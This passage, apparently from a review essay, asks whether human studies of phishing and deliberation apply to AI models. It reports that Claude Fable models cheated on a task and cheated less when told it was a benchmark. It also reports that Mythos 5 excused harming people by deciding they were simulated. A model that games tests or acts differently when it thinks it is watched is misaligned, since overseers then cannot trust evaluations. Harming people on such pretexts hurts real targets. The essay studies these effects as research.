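*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured that kind of unreliability with 544 questions that are easy for people. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers wrote the questions in groups of four close variants and built each group from a question that at least one model in a panel had got wrong, so the results overstate how often models fail at simple tasks in general.

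The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated try and every variant in a group. Given several chances, each of the five could find the right answers for every group, so they were able to do the tasks, but not reliably. For the least reliable of the 18 models, the gap between what it could do sometimes and what it could do every time was 80 percentage points.

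Nobody was trying to fool the models with these questions, whereas an attacker would look for the variants that the models get wrong and use only those. In an experiment with people, one unlucky wording among 36 emails hardly changes the average, and the experimenter has no reason to send it again.

Mistakes of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with them than with text. The simplest argument for stopping to think is that a careful reader notices the odd sender address or the slightly wrong logo. A person who looks at a page again may see what they missed, but a model that has misread the page may write a long and sensible chain of thought about something that isn't there.

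The same applies, less certainly, to Kelley and colleagues' tip about checking a website's domain name for odd letters. An agent that reads the address from a screenshot could misread it before it starts to reason. Even when the address is given as text, the *SyntaxBench* results suggest that reasoning might not help every model compare individual letters, though the tests didn't include fake domain names. Developers' effort seems better spent on ordinary software that compares the address with a list of genuine ones.

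### Knowing that it is a test

Participants in the phishing experiments knew what they were looking for. Researchers don't usually tell a model it is being tested, but recent models often suspect it. In 96% of runs of one pre-release AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

A model that considers whether it is being tested may not act differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) tested this by adding one line to a task that offered an obvious way to cheat. The line said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs with the line and 34% without it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the line made little difference (53% with it and 57% without). The work took a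 couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

If tests of manipulation have the same effect, a model will seem harder to fool in the laboratory than it is in use, as the participants in the phishing studies probably did. The error could also go the other way. In AISI's simulations of the July incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated, and this belief served as an excuse to do harm. People targeted by real scams seldom wonder whether they are in an experiment, so the human studies offer no guide to this problem.

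Anthropic's figures don't show which direction is more common. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the company's reviewing system judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In another LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company says little about how those choices changed. Researchers should be able to find out by running the same test with and without giving the model a reason to suspect a test, a comparison psychologists can rarely make with fraud.

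### The case for inherited human patterns

Models learn from text that people wrote, so they may have learnt human habits of thought. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) describes human deliberation as a long chain of thought too, a learned habit of producing one step after another. On this view, memorising a pattern of dots makes people reason worse because it keeps interrupting the chain. If so, cutting a model's reasoning short would be a fair equivalent of the human experiments, and their results should carry over to models better than the differences between people and models suggest.

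There is some evidence that people and language models share patterns of judgment. The associations Apsel and Jones found with stereotypes and with words like "cause" resemble those psychologists find in people. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues showed in 2024 that models, like people, tend to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) gave people and models a new kind of word analogy and found that distracting similarities in meaning hurt both. A new task is better evidence than a famous one, which a model may have read about. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that ChatGPT models solved most Cognitive Reflection Test problems even when told to give the shortest possible answer. This could be sound intuition of the kind De Neys describes, or the models may have seen many similar problems with their solutions.

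These similarities mostly concern first responses, so they don't show that deliberation changes those responses in the same way in people and models. The evidence on that question is less favourable. DeepSeek R1 reasoned for longer about sentences that people find hard to follow, but *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* questions whether the resemblance goes much deeper, partly because the model also reasoned for so long about easy sentences. In *CogGym*, the models' judgements remained far from human ones and were too confident and too uniform.

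Models don't reliably reproduce human quirks either. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reversed the order of the possible answers to a question about interest in politics. This lowered the share of people choosing one of the answers by about 4.4 percentage points. The same reversal lowered it by 10.6 points for a Mistral model and barely changed it for an OpenAI model.

Researchers could test inheritance better by giving people and models the same newly written emails or headlines, including genuine ones, and varying how much each could deliberate. Extra thinking would have to help and harm both on the same items, because people and models can have the same average score while failing on different ones. Researchers could also test a model before its reasoning training, when it has mostly learnt to predict human text. A human pattern already present at that stage probably came from the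 text, whereas one that appears only later more likely came from the rewards used in reasoning training. Pate and colleagues gave models the political texts from experiments on people and mostly found a poor match, but those experiments varied people's motives, not how long they had to think.
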